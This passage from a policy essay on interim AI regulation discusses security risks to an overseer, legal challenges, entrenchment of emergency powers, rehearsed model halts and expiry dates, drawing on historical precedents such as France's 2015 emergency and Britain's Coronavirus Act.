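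Thieves may target the overseer instead of the developer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Governments don't always protect sensitive material well. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, many from background checks for security clearances. Until an overseer has proved its security, its inspectors should examine models on the developer's own machines and take no copies away.

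Lawsuits can stop a stage after it has begun. In November 2021 the US workplace safety agency issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The Supreme Court blocked it two months later because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. An AI law should therefore explicitly grant the power to stop a model. It should also keep the other stages in force if a court strikes one down, so that a company that defeats the rule on appointing directors must still allow inspectors on site.

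Temporary powers may also outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament renewed it six times. When it ended two years later, a new law had already made several of its powers permanent. An interim AI authority could become entrenched in the same way, especially if each new model gave it a reason to ask for an extension.

### Rehearsals and expiry dates

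A regulator should practise stopping a model before it has to do so in an emergency. Twice a year it could order a developer to withdraw a model from a small group of customers within an hour. Officials would learn whether anyone answered the phone, whether the cloud companies complied, whether AI agents already at work stopped, and whether a hospital using the model had a backup. Barnett and Scher recommend similar fire drills for a national AI project, along with war games and simulated whistleblowing.

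Stock exchanges already rehearse trading halts. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and their rules require the most important trading firms to take part in at least one test a year. The halts worked four times in March 2020. But these halts are automatic, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide under pressure from the company and perhaps the White House. Rehearsals of an AI halt should therefore include the people who would sign the order.

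Interim authority should also have an expiry date. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 limited most of its emergency powers to two years and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep them. Most of the powers that remained in March 2022 lapsed that month. American lawmakers have considered a similar limit for AI. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in those three years, growing about a thousandfold. Interim control over directors or weights should probably expire after six months unless lawmakers renew it.

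A company might try to wait out an authority that was about to expire. To prevent this, the reporting duties, the inspectors and the power to delay a release could be permanent from the start. Only the interim officials' power over directors and weights would expire.
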